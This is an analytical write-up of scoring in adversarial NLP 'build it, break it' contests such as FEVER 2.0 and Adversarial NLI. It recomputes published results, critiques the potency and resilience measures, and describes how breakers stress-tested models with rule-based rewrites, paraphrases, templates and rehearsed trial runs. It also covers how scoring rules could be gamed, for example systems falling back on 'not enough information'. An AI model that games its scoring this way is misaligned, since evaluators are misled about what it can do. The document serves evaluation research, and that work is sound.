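The table gives the published scores, multiplied by 100 as the organisers did. The other columns come from *BIBI System Description* (Li, Cohn and Baldwin, 2017), which gives break rates for every combination of breaker and system. Li, Cohn and Baldwin were the University of Melbourne team, which entered as both builder and breaker.

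| Breaker | Pairs | Average share of pairs that broke a system | Average F1 on the original sentences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utrecht | 49 | 74.5% | 0.84 | 31.17 |
| Ohio State | 99 | 72.6% | 0.79 | 28.66 |
| Melbourne | 42 | 51.2% | 0.75 | 19.28 |
| VTeX | 97 | 18.2% | 0.83 | 7.48 |

### Two break rates that seem to conflict

The scores in the table are about half of what the formula should give. The same factor of two explains a disagreement between the published papers. Mahler and colleagues reported that Ohio State's pairs broke the systems 72.6% of the time on average, while the organisers reported that the six systems broke on 24% to 29% of all the breakers' pairs. If both figures were shares of pairs, Ohio State's 99 pairs alone would give a 25% break rate over all 287 pairs. The other three teams would then have broken almost nothing, even though Utrecht beat Ohio State.

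The organisers evidently counted broken pairs but divided by the number of sentences, which is twice the number of pairs. Li and colleagues report that 22.62% of Melbourne's 42 pairs broke Strawman, the naive baseline, but that would be 9.5 pairs. The figure matches 19 broken pairs divided by the 84 sentences in those pairs. Similarly, one network's rate against Ohio State was 34.84%, which is 34.5 of the 99 pairs or 69 of the 198 sentences. All 24 published rates correspond to whole numbers of broken pairs when the denominator is the number of sentences.

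Doubling the rates corrects this. Ohio State's average in Li and colleagues' table is 36.3%, which doubles to 72.6%, the team's own figure. The organisers' range of 24–29% becomes 49–57%. Cho (2017) also wrote in *Strawman* that his system trailed the best one by about 1%, or 6 cases. That percentage fits a count over the 574 sentences, since 6 is about 2% of the 287 pairs.

The error halved every score, so the ranking of the breakers doesn't change. But the systems were about twice as fragile as they appear in the organisers' table. This also means that checking only contested labels, as the organisers proposed, would save less work. If a builder contested every break against its system, the checkers would read about half of the pairs instead of a quarter.

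The organisers seem to have departed from their formula in a second way. The formula's weight, a system's development accuracy, is the same for every breaker, but Mahler and colleagues and Li and colleagues both describe the weight as the system's F1 on the original sentences in each breaker's own pairs. F1 behaves roughly like accuracy here. The averages Li and colleagues published range from 0.75 to 0.84, and multiplying them by the halved break rates gives the published scores almost exactly.

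The weight accounts for most of Utrecht's first-place lead over Ohio State. Utrecht's pairs broke systems 74.5% of the time and Ohio State's 72.6%, a gap about equal to the contribution of one Utrecht pair that broke all six systems. With the same weight for both teams, Utrecht would have led by about 0.8 points instead of 2.5. The rest of its lead came from choosing original sentences that the systems handled better. Rewarding that choice has some merit, because a failure on the edited sentence is more informative when the system handled the original well. But the organisers' stated reason for the weight was the general strength of the system.

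### Two winners among the builders

Ettinger and colleagues ranked the builders by average F1 over all the breakers' sentences, where higher is better. They also ranked them by the share of pairs that broke the system, where lower is better. The last column below uses a corrected denominator.

| System | Average F1 | Pairs broken, as published | Pairs broken, out of 287 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawman (naive baseline) | 0.528 | 25.43% | 146 (51%) |
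| Phrase-based network (Melbourne) | 0.518 | 24.39% | 140 (49%) |
| Bag-of-ngrams (counts words and short phrases) | 0.510 | 24.74% | 142 (49%) |
| Sentence-based network (Melbourne) | 0.490 | 28.57% | 164 (57%) |
| DCNN (older network run by the organisers) | 0.483 | 25.09% | 144 (50%) |
| RNTN (older network run by the organisers) | 0.457 | 25.96% | 149 (52%) |

Strawman won on F1 but came fourth on pairs broken, only six pairs behind the winner, the phrase-based network. Reversing one label turns a broken pair into an unbroken one and vice versa, so a judge who reversed one label in each of three pairs that broke Strawman but not the phrase-based network would have produced a tie between them.

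The two measures differ in how they treat pairs where the system gets both sentences wrong. If r is the share of pairs with both sentences right and b is the share with exactly one right, then accuracy over all sentences is r + b/2, while the break rate is b. A system can therefore lower its break rate by getting more pairs entirely right or by getting more pairs entirely wrong. DCNN broke on two fewer pairs than Strawman but had a much lower F1, probably because it got more pairs entirely wrong.

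Three invented systems with 100 pairs each show how far this can go.

| System | Both right | One right | Neither right | Accuracy | Pairs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 45 | 10 | 67.5% | 45% |
| B | 20 | 30 | 50 | 35% | 30% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% |

System C gets every sentence wrong but has no broken pairs, which is the best possible record. A system that answered "neutral" to every sentence in 2017 would have had the same result.

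It makes sense not to reward breakers for pairs that a system gets entirely wrong, because such pairs provide no evidence about the edit. But the organisers could have scored builders differently, ranking them by r, the share of pairs with both answers right. Under this ranking, A would score 45%, B 20% and C 0%. Gardner and colleagues later used the same measure as the consistency score for contrast sets.

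Pooling the pairs also gave the largest submissions the most influence over the builders' ranking. VTeX supplied about a third of the pairs, and most of VTeX's pairs broke no system. Li and colleagues also averaged the break rates over the four breakers, counting each team equally. This raises every system's break rate but doesn't change the ranking.

### Potency and resilience

The 2017 scores took every label on trust. For the fact-checking contest FEVER 2.0, the organisers used two measures that lower the weight of breakers who submit bad claims. Thorne and colleagues had introduced them in their study of automatic attacks on fact-checking systems. The breaker's score is

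potency(a) = c(a) × (1/|S|) Σ (1 − f(s, a))

The builder's score is

resilience(s) = Σ c(a) × f(s, a) / Σ c(a)

Here, a is a breaker, s is a system, S is the set of systems, and f(s, a) is the system's FEVER score on that breaker's claims, between 0 and 1. The correctness rate c(a) is the share of the breaker's claims that meet the conditions on grammar, label and guidelines. The sum for potency runs over the systems, and the sums for resilience run over the breakers.

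A breaker's potency is the average share of the available score that systems lose on its claims, multiplied by the share of those claims that are correct. For example, if systems lose 80% of the available score on average and three-quarters of the claims are correct, the potency is 0.75 × 0.80 = 60%. A system's resilience is the average of its results against the breakers, with more weight given to breakers with higher correctness rates.

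The correctness rate, c, made a big difference to the scores in the study of automatic attacks. Raw potency is the score with c set to 1. Three of the attacks used SEARs, the automatic search for meaning-preserving replacements mentioned earlier, and differed in the predictions used to find the replacements.

| Attack | Raw potency | Correctness rate | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules | 63.16% | 89.5% | 56.53% |
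| Unaltered claims, for comparison | 44.79% | 97.0% | 43.46% |
| SEARs, all the FEVER development claims | 57.84% | 62.5% | 36.15% |
| SEARs, a sample of 1,000 of those claims | 53.90% | 55.0% | 29.65% |
| SEARs, a film-review classifier | 47.36% | 50.0% | 23.68% |
| Automatic paraphrase | 65.64% | 34.0% | 22.32% |

The paraphrase attack had the highest raw potency but the lowest final potency. Two-thirds of its claims were ungrammatical, wrongly labelled or otherwise outside the guidelines, so ranking by raw potency would have put the worst-written claims first. Finding the SEARs rules on all the development claims took over two months, compared with about a day on the sample, but it produced more correct claims as well as more errors.

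Thorne and colleagues estimated each correctness rate from about 100 claims, so the rates are quite uncertain. With 34 correct claims out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be between 25% and 43%, which would put the potency of the paraphrase attack between about 16% and 28%. The last two places in the table are effectively tied, but the handwritten rules' lead is much too large to be due to sampling error.

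### The FEVER 2.0 results

The 2019 contest had three qualifying breakers and a baseline of handwritten rules. The average loss column shows potency divided by the correctness rate.

| Breaker | Average loss | Correctness rate | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab | 78.8% | 84.81% | 66.83% |
| CUNLP | 68.5% | 81.44% | 55.79% |
| NbAuzDrLqg (Kim and Allan) | 79.6% | 64.71% | 51.54% |
| Rule-based baseline | 60.3% | 82.33% | 49.68% |
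| Papelo (did not qualify) | 71.2% | 91.00% | 64.79% |

Kim and Allan's claims lowered the systems' scores the most, but the team finished last among the three qualifiers because its correctness rate was low. Much of this came from one labeling decision, in which the annotators rejected the team's labels for 17 claims about facts that Wikipedia leaves unclear. If they had accepted all 17 claims, the team's correctness rate would have risen to about 82% and its potency by about 13 points to about 65%, putting it second, just behind TMLab.

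The next table ranks the builders by resilience and gives their FEVER scores on the ordinary test for comparison. Thorne and colleagues included the four best systems from the 2018 contest (UNC, UCLMR, Athene and Papelo), three new ones and the baseline.

| System | Ordinary FEVER score | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Papelo | 57.36% | 37.31% |
| UCLMR | 62.52% | 35.83% |
| DOMLIN | 68.46% | 35.82% |
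| CUNLP | 67.08% | 32.92% |
| UNC | 64.21% | 30.47% |
| Athene | 61.58% | 25.35% |
| GPLSI | 58.07% | 19.63% |
| Baseline | 27.45% | 11.06% |

Papelo's system was second from last on the ordinary test and first on resilience. It had also been the most resilient in the study of automatic attacks, and Thorne and colleagues explained why. On the rule-based claims, it found much less of the right evidence than before and mostly answered "not enough information". That answer earns credit without evidence, so giving it lowers the score less than a wrong verdict does.

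The contest's rules required each breaker to submit equal numbers of claims with each of the three labels. On such a set, a system that always answered "not enough information" would have a FEVER score and a resilience of 33.3%. If it had replaced the baseline in the table, it would have come fourth of eight, ahead of CUNLP and UNC. Resilience of about a third is therefore weak evidence that a system can handle difficult claims. Reporting the score separately for each label would show whether a system owed its rank to answering "not enough information" often.

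### Mislabelled claims inside the potency formula

Multiplying by the correctness rate lowers the scores of careless breakers, but the result isn't the share of claims that really broke the system. Suppose a breaker submits 100 claims against one system. Seventy are valid, and 14 of those fool the system. The other 30 have wrong labels, and 27 of those count as fooling it, mostly because the system answers correctly and so disagrees with the label.

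| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Potency | 0.70 × (14 + 27) / 100 | 28.7% |
| Verified error rate | 14 / 100 | 14% |
| Error rate on valid claims | 14 / 70 | 20% |

Potency is about twice the verified error rate here because the formula assumes that the system fails equally often on valid and invalid claims. It counts 70% of the 41 apparent failures, but the system failed on 20% of the valid claims and 90% of the invalid ones.

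In general, let v be the failure rate on valid claims and m the failure rate on invalid ones. Potency is c × (cv + (1 − c)m), and the verified error rate is cv. The difference between them is

c(1 − c)(m − v)

In the example this is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 14.7 points. The difference is zero only when all or none of the claims are valid, or when the system fails equally often on valid and invalid claims. Equal failure is a reasonable assumption for claims that are only ungrammatical, since a missing "the" doesn't change the right answer. It is a bad assumption for mislabelled claims, and it gets worse as systems improve. A perfect system never fails on valid claims but is always marked wrong on mislabelled ones, so a breaker with 70% correct labels would have a potency of 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% without finding any errors.

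The FEVER 2.0 organisers annotated every submitted claim, so they could have simply counted the failures on valid ones. When a program generates thousands of claims, estimating the correctness rate from a sample takes much less work than checking them all.

Thorne and colleagues published enough results to make a rough version of that count. They listed the systems' average scores on the valid claims for each type of attack, leaving out types with five or fewer valid claims. Averaging over the listed claims gives the loss on valid claims, and multiplying that loss by the correctness rate gives an estimate of the verified loss.

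| Breaker | Loss on all claims | Loss on the listed valid claims | Published potency | Estimated verified loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab | 78.8% | 68.4% | 66.8% | 58.0% |
| CUNLP | 68.5% | 69.2% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Kim and Allan | 79.6% | 75.4% | 51.5% | 48.8% |

The order stays the same, but TMLab's lead over CUNLP shrinks from 11 points to less than 2. Some of that change may come from the small attack types missing from the list, so the estimate is less reliable for TMLab, which has 53 listed claims, than for CUNLP, which has 389.

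The same problem affects resilience. Suppose a system gets 80% of valid claims right. One breaker's claims are all valid, so the system scores 0.8 on them. Half of a second breaker's claims are mislabelled, and the system's answers never match the wrong labels, so it scores 0.4 on that set. Its resilience is (1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) / 1.5 = 67%. The weights reduce the second breaker's influence, but the system still loses 13 points for mistakes that weren't its own. If the organisers know which claims are invalid, they should drop them before scoring the builders.

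A contest may, however, want to penalize breakers for invalid claims. The verified error rate does this without the distortion, because invalid claims stay in the denominator. The 2022 DADC contest used it under the name "validated model error rate". In a submission of 100 questions, each success (a question that fooled the model) that the validator rejects lowers the team's score by one percentage point, while rejecting any other question leaves the score unchanged. Kovatchev and colleagues claimed 62%, so ten rejected successes would have lowered their score to 52%. Under potency, every rejection lowers the correctness rate and therefore the score, whether or not the question had fooled a system.

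### Items written against one of the builders

Breakers often attacked some systems harder than others, and none of these scores adjust for that. Melbourne's 2017 breaking program practised on the team's own sentence-based network, which the team called an "imaginary enemy", and chose which words to change according to how that network reacted.

The resulting 42 pairs broke the sentence-based network 33 times (79%) and each of the other five systems between 17 and 23 times (40–55%). The Melbourne team had entered the same network as a builder, so it had in effect trained an attack on its own entry. That network had the most pairs broken, 15 more than the next-worst system, and most of this gap came from its having been the target. Without Melbourne's pairs it would still have been last, but by only 4 pairs, with 131 of 245 broken.

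This effect can be large when breakers keep only their successes. Suppose two systems each misread 20% of all sentences and share half of their errors. If breakers attack only the first system and submit only the sentences that fool it, the first system scores 0% on that set and the second scores 50%, although they are equally accurate overall.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect with 18 language models. Nobody wrote new items for their main experiment. They took existing test sets and used an algorithm called AFLite to remove the examples that one chosen model, the adversary, found easy. It works in rounds:

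1. The adversary turns each example into a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. The algorithm trains 64 simple classifiers on these numbers, each using a different random part of the training data.
3. It removes every test example that at least 75% of the classifiers get right.
4. It repeats the process with the remaining data until few examples are left to remove.

The experimenters filtered the test data with each of the 18 models as the adversary, then tested all 18 on what remained. On the inference dataset MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, every model scored lower and none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%.

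It was also unfair to the adversary. When the test had been filtered with the same underlying model, models usually dropped several places in the ranking and none rose, though the weakest had no room to fall. The rest of the ranking was unstable too, partly because scores on the two inference datasets were bunched between 35% and 45%, where a few examples can change a model's place.

People also disagreed more on the examples that stronger adversaries left behind. MNLI has labels from five annotators for each example, so the experimenters could measure how often the annotators agreed.

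| Adversary used to filter MNLI | Annotator agreement on the remaining examples |
|---|---|
| No filtering | 88.5% |
| MiniBERTa, smallest version | 87.2% |
| BERT-Base | 81.3% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 75.4% |
| DeBERTa-Large, version 3 | 73.2% |

Agreement was about 91% on the examples the algorithm removed in its first round, whichever model was the adversary. So comparisons between models on the filtered tests depend heavily on the labels most open to dispute. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the remaining examples were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled.

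Filtering a test set differs from a breaking contest because no person searches for weaknesses. Phang and colleagues therefore also looked at two datasets that people had written against a model. One was Adversarial NLI, whose second and third rounds targeted RoBERTa-Large. The researchers trained all 18 models on ordinary inference data and tested them on each round. On the second and third rounds, most models scored at about chance, only the largest DeBERTa models did better, and RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance. This RoBERTa-Large was a fresh copy, trained on different data from the model the crowd workers had attacked, so the disadvantage carries over to other systems built on the same base model.

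There is less evidence from human-written items than from filtering. Only two of the 18 models had served as targets, and neither was among the strongest models, whose rankings filtering had distorted most. Stronger models still generally did better on these datasets, so the items had some use for comparing systems, and they were unfair mainly to the system they were written against.

Phang and colleagues recommended testing a wide range of models and not using the adversary to measure how hard a dataset is. They also suggested filtering with several adversaries, which could spread the disadvantage among them but wouldn't fix the concentration of disputed examples. A breaking contest can do something similar by letting breakers attack every system. FEVER 2.0 came close to this, because its test service returned scores for all the hosted systems and the final scores were averages over them.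 Li and colleagues published results for each combination of breaker and system, which lets readers see where an attack mainly affected one builder's system.

WMT's 2025 contest for translation metrics adds the breakers' examples to the test sets that all participants score. The 2026 edition lets participants skip language pairs that their systems don't support, apart from the official ones, so two metrics may not cover the same pairs. A fair comparison between them has to use only the pairs that both scored.

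CUNLP had the opposite advantage in 2019, because it was both a breaker and a builder and then became the only fixer. It worked on the same weaknesses it had attacked, in handling claims that need several pieces of evidence and claims about dates. The repairs raised its resilience from 32.92% to 36.61%, which moved it from fourth place to second, while the other builders' scores did not change. The published figures show that the organisers calculated resilience from four sets of claims, including the rule-based baseline's, and that CUNLP's own set had 26% of the weight. If the whole gain had come from that set, the system's score on it would have risen by about 14 points. The repaired system also gained 1.72 points on the ordinary FEVER test, so at least some of the improvement was general. The organisers could have measured how much by recalculating CUNLP's resilience without its own claims.

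## How the rules could be gamed

Each scoring rule in these contests rewarded some behaviour that the organisers did not want. Contestants sometimes behaved that way, but the records rarely show that they did it for the points. Only one case below involved outright cheating, in a paid task on web pages.

### Short lists of safe items

In 2017, a breaker's score depended on the share of its pairs that broke the systems, so sending more pairs earned no extra credit. The organisers had asked for 100 pairs, but a team did better if it left out those that seemed least likely to work. Utrecht won with 49, though that may be all the team had, since good pairs were hard to write.

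Ohio State's results show how a shorter list might have raised a team's score. Its 99 pairs broke the six systems about 431 times out of a possible 594, or 72.6%. Four of the pairs broke no system. Without them the rate would have been 431 out of 570, or 75.6%, higher than Utrecht's 74.5%. The team couldn't test its pairs in advance, because breakers in 2017 couldn't run the systems. The 2022 contest required 100 questions from every team and didn't allow withdrawals, which removed the incentive to submit a shorter list.

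### Claims with only one label

FEVER 2.0 required each breaker to submit equal numbers of supported, refuted and "not enough information" claims. "Not enough information" claims take less work to write, because the breaker doesn't have to supply evidence. The team Papelo submitted only claims of this kind. Thorne and colleagues judged 91.00% of them correct, the highest rate in the contest, and the entry's potency of 64.79% would have put the team second. They published the figures but left the entry out of the ranking and the builders' scores. They didn't say why the team submitted only one kind.

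Leaving the entry out also protected the builders' ranking. A system that always answered "not enough information" would get a third of each balanced set right and all of Papelo's set. Including Papelo's claims would have raised that system's resilience from 33% to 48%, while the average for the real systems would hardly have changed. Papelo had also entered a system that tended to give this answer on difficult claims, so Papelo's claims could have helped it as a builder. The published figures don't show how its system did on those claims.

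The exclusion also discarded a useful result. The systems lost 71% of the available score on these claims, so they often found support or contradiction where the annotators agreed there was none. A milder rule would calculate the loss separately for each label and average the three, counting a missing label as zero. Papelo would then have scored about 22%.

### Easy claims added for balance

To follow the balance rule, some teams added claims to even out their labels. Kim and Allan had written mostly supported and refuted claims, so they included 30 ordinary "not enough information" claims in their entry of 203. They described these 30 as not particularly adversarial. TMLab, the winner, wrote supported claims by hand to balance its entry.

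Under potency, though, easy claims can pay. Suppose a breaker's claims have a correctness rate c and cause an average loss L, and the breaker adds a few correct claims that cause a smaller loss l. Potency rises if

l / L > 2 − 1/c

A breaker with many incorrect claims can raise their potency score by adding easy, correct ones. If 90% of the breaker's existing claims are correct, new correct claims must cause at least 89% of the existing average loss to avoid lowering the score, so adding easy claims lowers it. If 60% are correct, a third of the average loss is enough. Below 50%, even correct claims that every system gets right raise the score. For example, 100 claims with a correctness rate of 40% and an average loss of 90% have a potency of 36%. Adding 20 correct claims that every system gets right raises the correctness rate to 50% and lowers the average loss to 75%, so the potency rises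 to 37.5%.

Kim and Allan gained nothing from padding their entry with easy claims. Their published decisions cover 101 claims, including 12 of the easy ones, and the organisers' results list the other 18 easy claims. The scored half of the entry therefore seems to have contained 102 claims, including those 18, on which the systems averaged 76%. Without them, the team's correctness rate would have been about 57% and its average loss about 92%, giving a potency of 52.4% instead of 51.5%.

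The verified error rate removes the incentive to submit easy claims. Each one adds to the number of claims submitted but seldom adds a success, so it almost always lowers the score.

### One template, a hundred claims

Almost half of Kim and Allan's entry to FEVER 2.0 came from a single template. A program extracted regions, their areas and the larger regions that contain them, then generated 100 claims comparing regions by size, 50 supported and 50 refuted. FEVER 2.0 rejected claims already in the original dataset, but no rule limited how similar a breaker's own claims could be to each other.

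Some repetition is useful. The 2017 organisers wanted several pairs testing the same phenomenon before drawing a conclusion. No system scored on any of the 38 valid size comparisons, which is much better evidence than one failure. But the last few comparisons showed almost nothing new about the systems and still counted as much as any other claim.

One remedy is to calculate the loss for each type of attack and then average those losses. The table shows this calculation for the organisers' results on valid claims, which leave out types with five or fewer such claims.

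| Breaker | Average loss, each claim counts equally | Average loss, each type counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Allan | 75.4% | 61.8% |
| CUNLP | 69.2% | 68.3% |
| TMLab | 68.4% | 81.0% |

Kim and Allan drop from first place to last, because their easy claims now count as much as the template. But TMLab gains 13 points just because its nine paraphrases, on which every system scored zero, now count as much as its 44 other claims. The breakers had described their own types of attack, so under this rule a team could put its few best claims in a separate type. To prevent this, the organisers would have to define the types themselves.

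### How the security contest merged duplicates

The security contest awarded points for each bug, so a breaker could have tried to report one fault many times. Software couldn't reliably detect this, because two tests that look different can expose the same mistake in a program. *Build It, Break It*, a 2015 paper on the contest's early runs, explains that the organisers left it to the builders to identify duplicates. If a builder's repair after the breaking phase made several failed tests pass, those tests counted as one bug and the builder got points back. The organisers only had to check that each repair dealt with a single mistake.

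The scoring also discouraged duplicates. Breakers lost the points for their own duplicates after the repairs, and teams that found the same bug split its points equally. The organisers limited the number of tests a team could submit against one program. Parker and colleagues reduced the limit for ordinary errors from ten to five after their first contest.

In the first contest, builders covered 2,252 failed tests with 375 repairs, about six tests per repair. The organisers rejected 30 repairs, and most checks took a minute or two. But the reference program accepted 9,482 tests in total. About three-quarters of them never went through this process, and any duplicates among them still counted.

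Many builders skipped the repairs, especially if they had no chance of a prize. In a sample of teams from the third contest, 38% repaired every bug and 38% repaired none. The organisers had offered prizes to lower-placed teams to encourage repairs, but participation didn't increase. When Parker and colleagues analysed what made breakers successful, they used the scores from before the repairs, because they couldn't tell with confidence which bugs were the same.

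The third contest also had a loophole. Security bugs earned four times as many points as ordinary errors, and breakers could make an ordinary error look like a security bug by getting the program under attack out of sync with the reference program. The organisers noticed this only afterwards and reclassified the bugs in their data. They didn't say whether anyone had done it deliberately, but they thought breakers might have spent more time on real security bugs if the errors had been classified correctly from the start.

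The language contests had no equivalent way to merge duplicates. Ettinger and colleagues ran no fixing phase in 2017, and FEVER 2.0 used its fixing phase only to measure improvement. It didn't split points either, so two teams with the same attack would both have received full potency. The three qualifying teams in FEVER 2.0 used quite different methods, and nothing suggests they shared any.

The security method would also be hard to transfer to NLP. A programmer's repair changes particular lines of code, and an organiser can see whether it fixes a single mistake. Retraining a neural network changes its behaviour on all kinds of input at once, so if it then gets two claims right that it used to get wrong, the two errors needn't have had the same cause. Repairs written as explicit rules are easier to judge. CUNLP, for example, added arithmetic rules for dates, and if one such rule had fixed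 dozens of claims, an organiser could have counted them as one weakness.

### Choosing passages and rehearsing attacks

Kovatchev and colleagues, who won in 2022, sometimes skipped a passage because its subject was very well known, it was too simple, or it contained no other names that might mislead the model. They wrote several questions about promising passages. They reported all this openly, but it means their 62% error rate was measured on passages that suited their attacks.

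A team could raise its score considerably by skipping passages that make it hard to fool the model. Suppose a team fools the model with 70% of its questions on rich passages and 20% on plain ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Its success rate would be 45% if it had to write one question for every passage, but 70% if it could skip the plain ones. Adversarial NLI prevented this by assigning each writer a passage and a target label. A contest that allows skipping could at least publish how many passages each team skipped.

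The winners also tested many kinds of question before choosing the ones for their official entry. To keep the entry fair, they ran these trials before the contest opened or after they had submitted. Another team could have tried each question in practice runs and entered only those that worked. The ban on withdrawing questions wouldn't have prevented that, because the failed questions would never have been entered.

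FEVER 2.0 let breakers test 50 claims on the systems twice a day, so trying out a full entry of 1,000 would have taken ten days. Kim and Allan tested each type of attack this way, and for five trial claims they published which systems had given the right label. A breaker could therefore learn enough to submit only successful claims. No team reported doing so, and Kim and Allan evidently didn't, since they submitted the 30 easy ones. The organisers could have kept one or two systems off the test server to see whether an attack worked on systems the breaker hadn't practised on.

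In the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, Nie and colleagues trained several copies of the model from different random starting points and picked one at random for each attempt, so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy. Writers could still exploit weaknesses that the copies shared. RoBERTa models, the type under attack, scored 19.3% on the second round's test and 20.4% on the third's, well below the 33% expected from guessing. BERT, an older type, scored 32.6% and 33.4% after training on similar data. Nie and colleagues suggested using a more varied group of models in future rounds.

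### The answer that needs no evidence

Builders had an incentive of their own in FEVER, because "not enough information" was the only answer that earned credit without evidence. Suppose a system considers all three labels equally likely and finds complete evidence half the time. "Not enough information" then earns credit with a probability of 1/3, and "supported" with a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. In general, if r is the chance of finding the evidence, "supported" is the better answer only if

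p(supported) × r > p(not enough information)

With r at 0.5, the system should answer "supported" only if it considers that label more than twice as likely.

Papelo's system did roughly this in the study of automatic attacks, falling back on "not enough information". Thorne and colleagues reported that it retrieved 71.47% of the necessary evidence for the original claims but only 50.00% for the versions rewritten by rule. Its FEVER score fell by 17.5 points, the smallest drop among the four strongest systems. Enhanced ESIM also gave the same answer to most of the rewritten claims, but that answer was "supported". It lost 31.2 points even though it still found 80.93% of the evidence.

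The evidence rule explains only part of that difference. On the rewritten claims, it lowered Enhanced ESIM's score by 5.3 points (the gap between label accuracy and FEVER score) and Papelo's by only 0.9. The rest of the difference came from wrong labels. Papelo's builders also can't have designed the system to win on resilience, because they entered it in the 2018 contest, before Thorne and colleagues introduced that measure.

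Organisers could discourage the fallback answer by limiting how often a system may use it on ordinary claims that have evidence. Brown and colleagues proposed an image contest that similarly limits how often a system may refuse to answer.

### Teams that repair what they attacked

FEVER 2.0 kept half of each breaker's claims hidden from the fixers, but a fixer who wrote the attack already knows how the hidden half was made. CUNLP, the only fixer, had also been a breaker. Its attack used rules that changed "in 2001" to "4 years before 2005", for example, and its fix added rules for that kind of arithmetic. Of the 389 CUNLP claims in the organisers' breakdown, 118 (30%) depended on dates.

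Kim and Allan's paper makes the repair look far more effective than it was by comparing two different measures. The 32.92% it gives for before the repair is the system's resilience, while the 68.80% it gives for after is the score on the ordinary FEVER test, which was already 67.08% before the repair.

Banning teams from taking several roles would probably be a mistake. In the security contests, breakers who had also built a working program found about four more security bugs on average than those who hadn't. The organisers could instead hold back whole types of attack for the test. Even if CUNLP had worked only from other teams' attacks, an improvement on its own date claims in the test would have been suspect. But an improvement on types that nobody on the team had seen would have been good evidence of a general repair.

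A team that both builds a system and writes attacks could also avoid writing attacks that its own system would fail. No team reported doing this, and the pairs Melbourne wrote in 2017 were most effective against its own network.

### Arguable labels and paid writers

If nobody checks the labels, a writer can earn a break either by finding a weakness in the system or by choosing a label the system is unlikely to give. The 2017 rules rewarded both equally. The organisers found questionable labels, but that isn't evidence of bad faith, because some sentences were hard to label, and Utrecht and Ohio State published their reasons for many of their choices.

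Clearer evidence comes from *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011), which describes a task that paid crowd workers to find web pages that a program would misclassify. One program looked for hate speech and another for adult content. Workers earned 1 cent for every five web addresses and up to 50 cents for each page that the program got wrong. Other people, whom the researchers trusted, decided what each page contained.

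The top bonus was worth as much as the basic pay for 250 pages. A worker could double the basic pay by sending in random pages and disputing every classification, as long as the judges wrongly agreed with the worker once in 250 times. The researchers reported many such attempts, in which people submitted random addresses and always insisted that the program was wrong.

Honest workers also tended to submit harmless pages that the program had flagged, although the researchers hadn't wanted this. Fewer than one web page in a thousand contains hate speech, so these pages were much easier to find than hate speech that the program had missed. Missing hate speech was the more serious error, but both kinds of error paid the same.

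Attenberg and colleagues responded by splitting the job into two tasks, one for each kind of error. In the task for missed hate speech, the software could immediately reject any page that the program had clearly flagged, so a worker gained nothing by disputing it. They also tied the bonus to the program's confidence, paying the full 50 cents for an error made with complete confidence and less for less confident errors.

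The table compares the final design with the usual method, in which people check pages sampled evenly across the program's confidence levels.

| Program | Errors among sampled pages | Errors among pages that workers submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | just over 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the program had been completely confident that a harmful page was harmless. Such errors were rare in the samples. But nearly three-quarters of the submitted pages didn't expose errors, so judges had to look at about four pages for each error they confirmed.

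Paying more for confident errors could reward workers for mislabeling easy pages. The program is probably right about such a page and very confident, so the worker's false claim of an error would earn close to the largest bonus. Judges therefore need to be especially careful with claims that would earn the largest bonuses.

Nie and colleagues used a simpler scheme for Adversarial NLI. They paid writers a standard rate, plus a bonus only if the model was wrong and other people confirmed the writer's label. A writer who disputed a correct answer from the model therefore earned nothing extra unless the verifiers made a mistake. Writers still received the standard rate when they failed to fool the model, and nobody checked those examples, so a careless writer risked only the bonus. Nie and colleagues thought this setup gave writers better incentives than ordinary data collection.

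They also had some writers contribute only to the test set. People who write many examples develop habits, such as using "never" when they want a contradiction, and a model trained on their work can score points by learning those habits. The next table gives accuracy on the whole test set and on the part written by the test-only writers.

| Model and training data | Whole test | Test-only writers |
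|---|---|---|
| BERT, older datasets only | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| BERT, with Adversarial NLI added | 49.3% | 44.2% |
| RoBERTa, older datasets only | 32.8% | 33.7% |
| RoBERTa, with Adversarial NLI added | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Before the models had trained on Adversarial NLI, examples by writers whose work was kept out of the training data were no harder for them than the rest. After training, the models scored 4 to 5 points lower on those writers' examples than on the others. The gain from training was about a fifth smaller for the unfamiliar writers, so some of it probably came from learning the familiar writers' habits. Nie and colleagues called the differences negligible, which seems too generous.

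### Items written by language models

TMLab's winning entry in 2019 included claims written by a modified version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The team gave the model text from two linked Wikipedia pages and some keywords. People then labelled the claims and added the evidence. The team described this method openly. It had a correctness rate of 84.81%, the highest of the qualifying teams, so using a model to write claims didn't lead to unusually bad labels.

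Current models write much better than earlier ones and could give a contestant hundreds of candidates in a few minutes. The contestant could then submit only those that fooled the target. If a contest scores the share of successful items, generating more candidates doesn't in itself raise the score, but it gives the contestant more to choose from. It also produces more false breaks, as repeated attempts by human writers do. Limits on trial runs, like the one in FEVER 2.0, therefore matter more than limits on the size of an entry.

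The risk is greater if a language model also judges the entries, because a contestant could test items on a similar model and submit those whose wrong labels it accepted. People would then need to check at least a random sample of each entry's accepted breaks, and reject or rescore any entry whose sample contained many errors.

Whether to ban model-written items depends on what the contest is for. A ban makes sense if the organisers want to know how easily people can fool a system, although it would be hard to enforce. If they only want to find weaknesses, it matters little who wrote an item, as long as people have checked its label. Breakers in FEVER 2.0 had to explain how they generated each attack, and a contest with the same rule could report human-written and model-written items separately.
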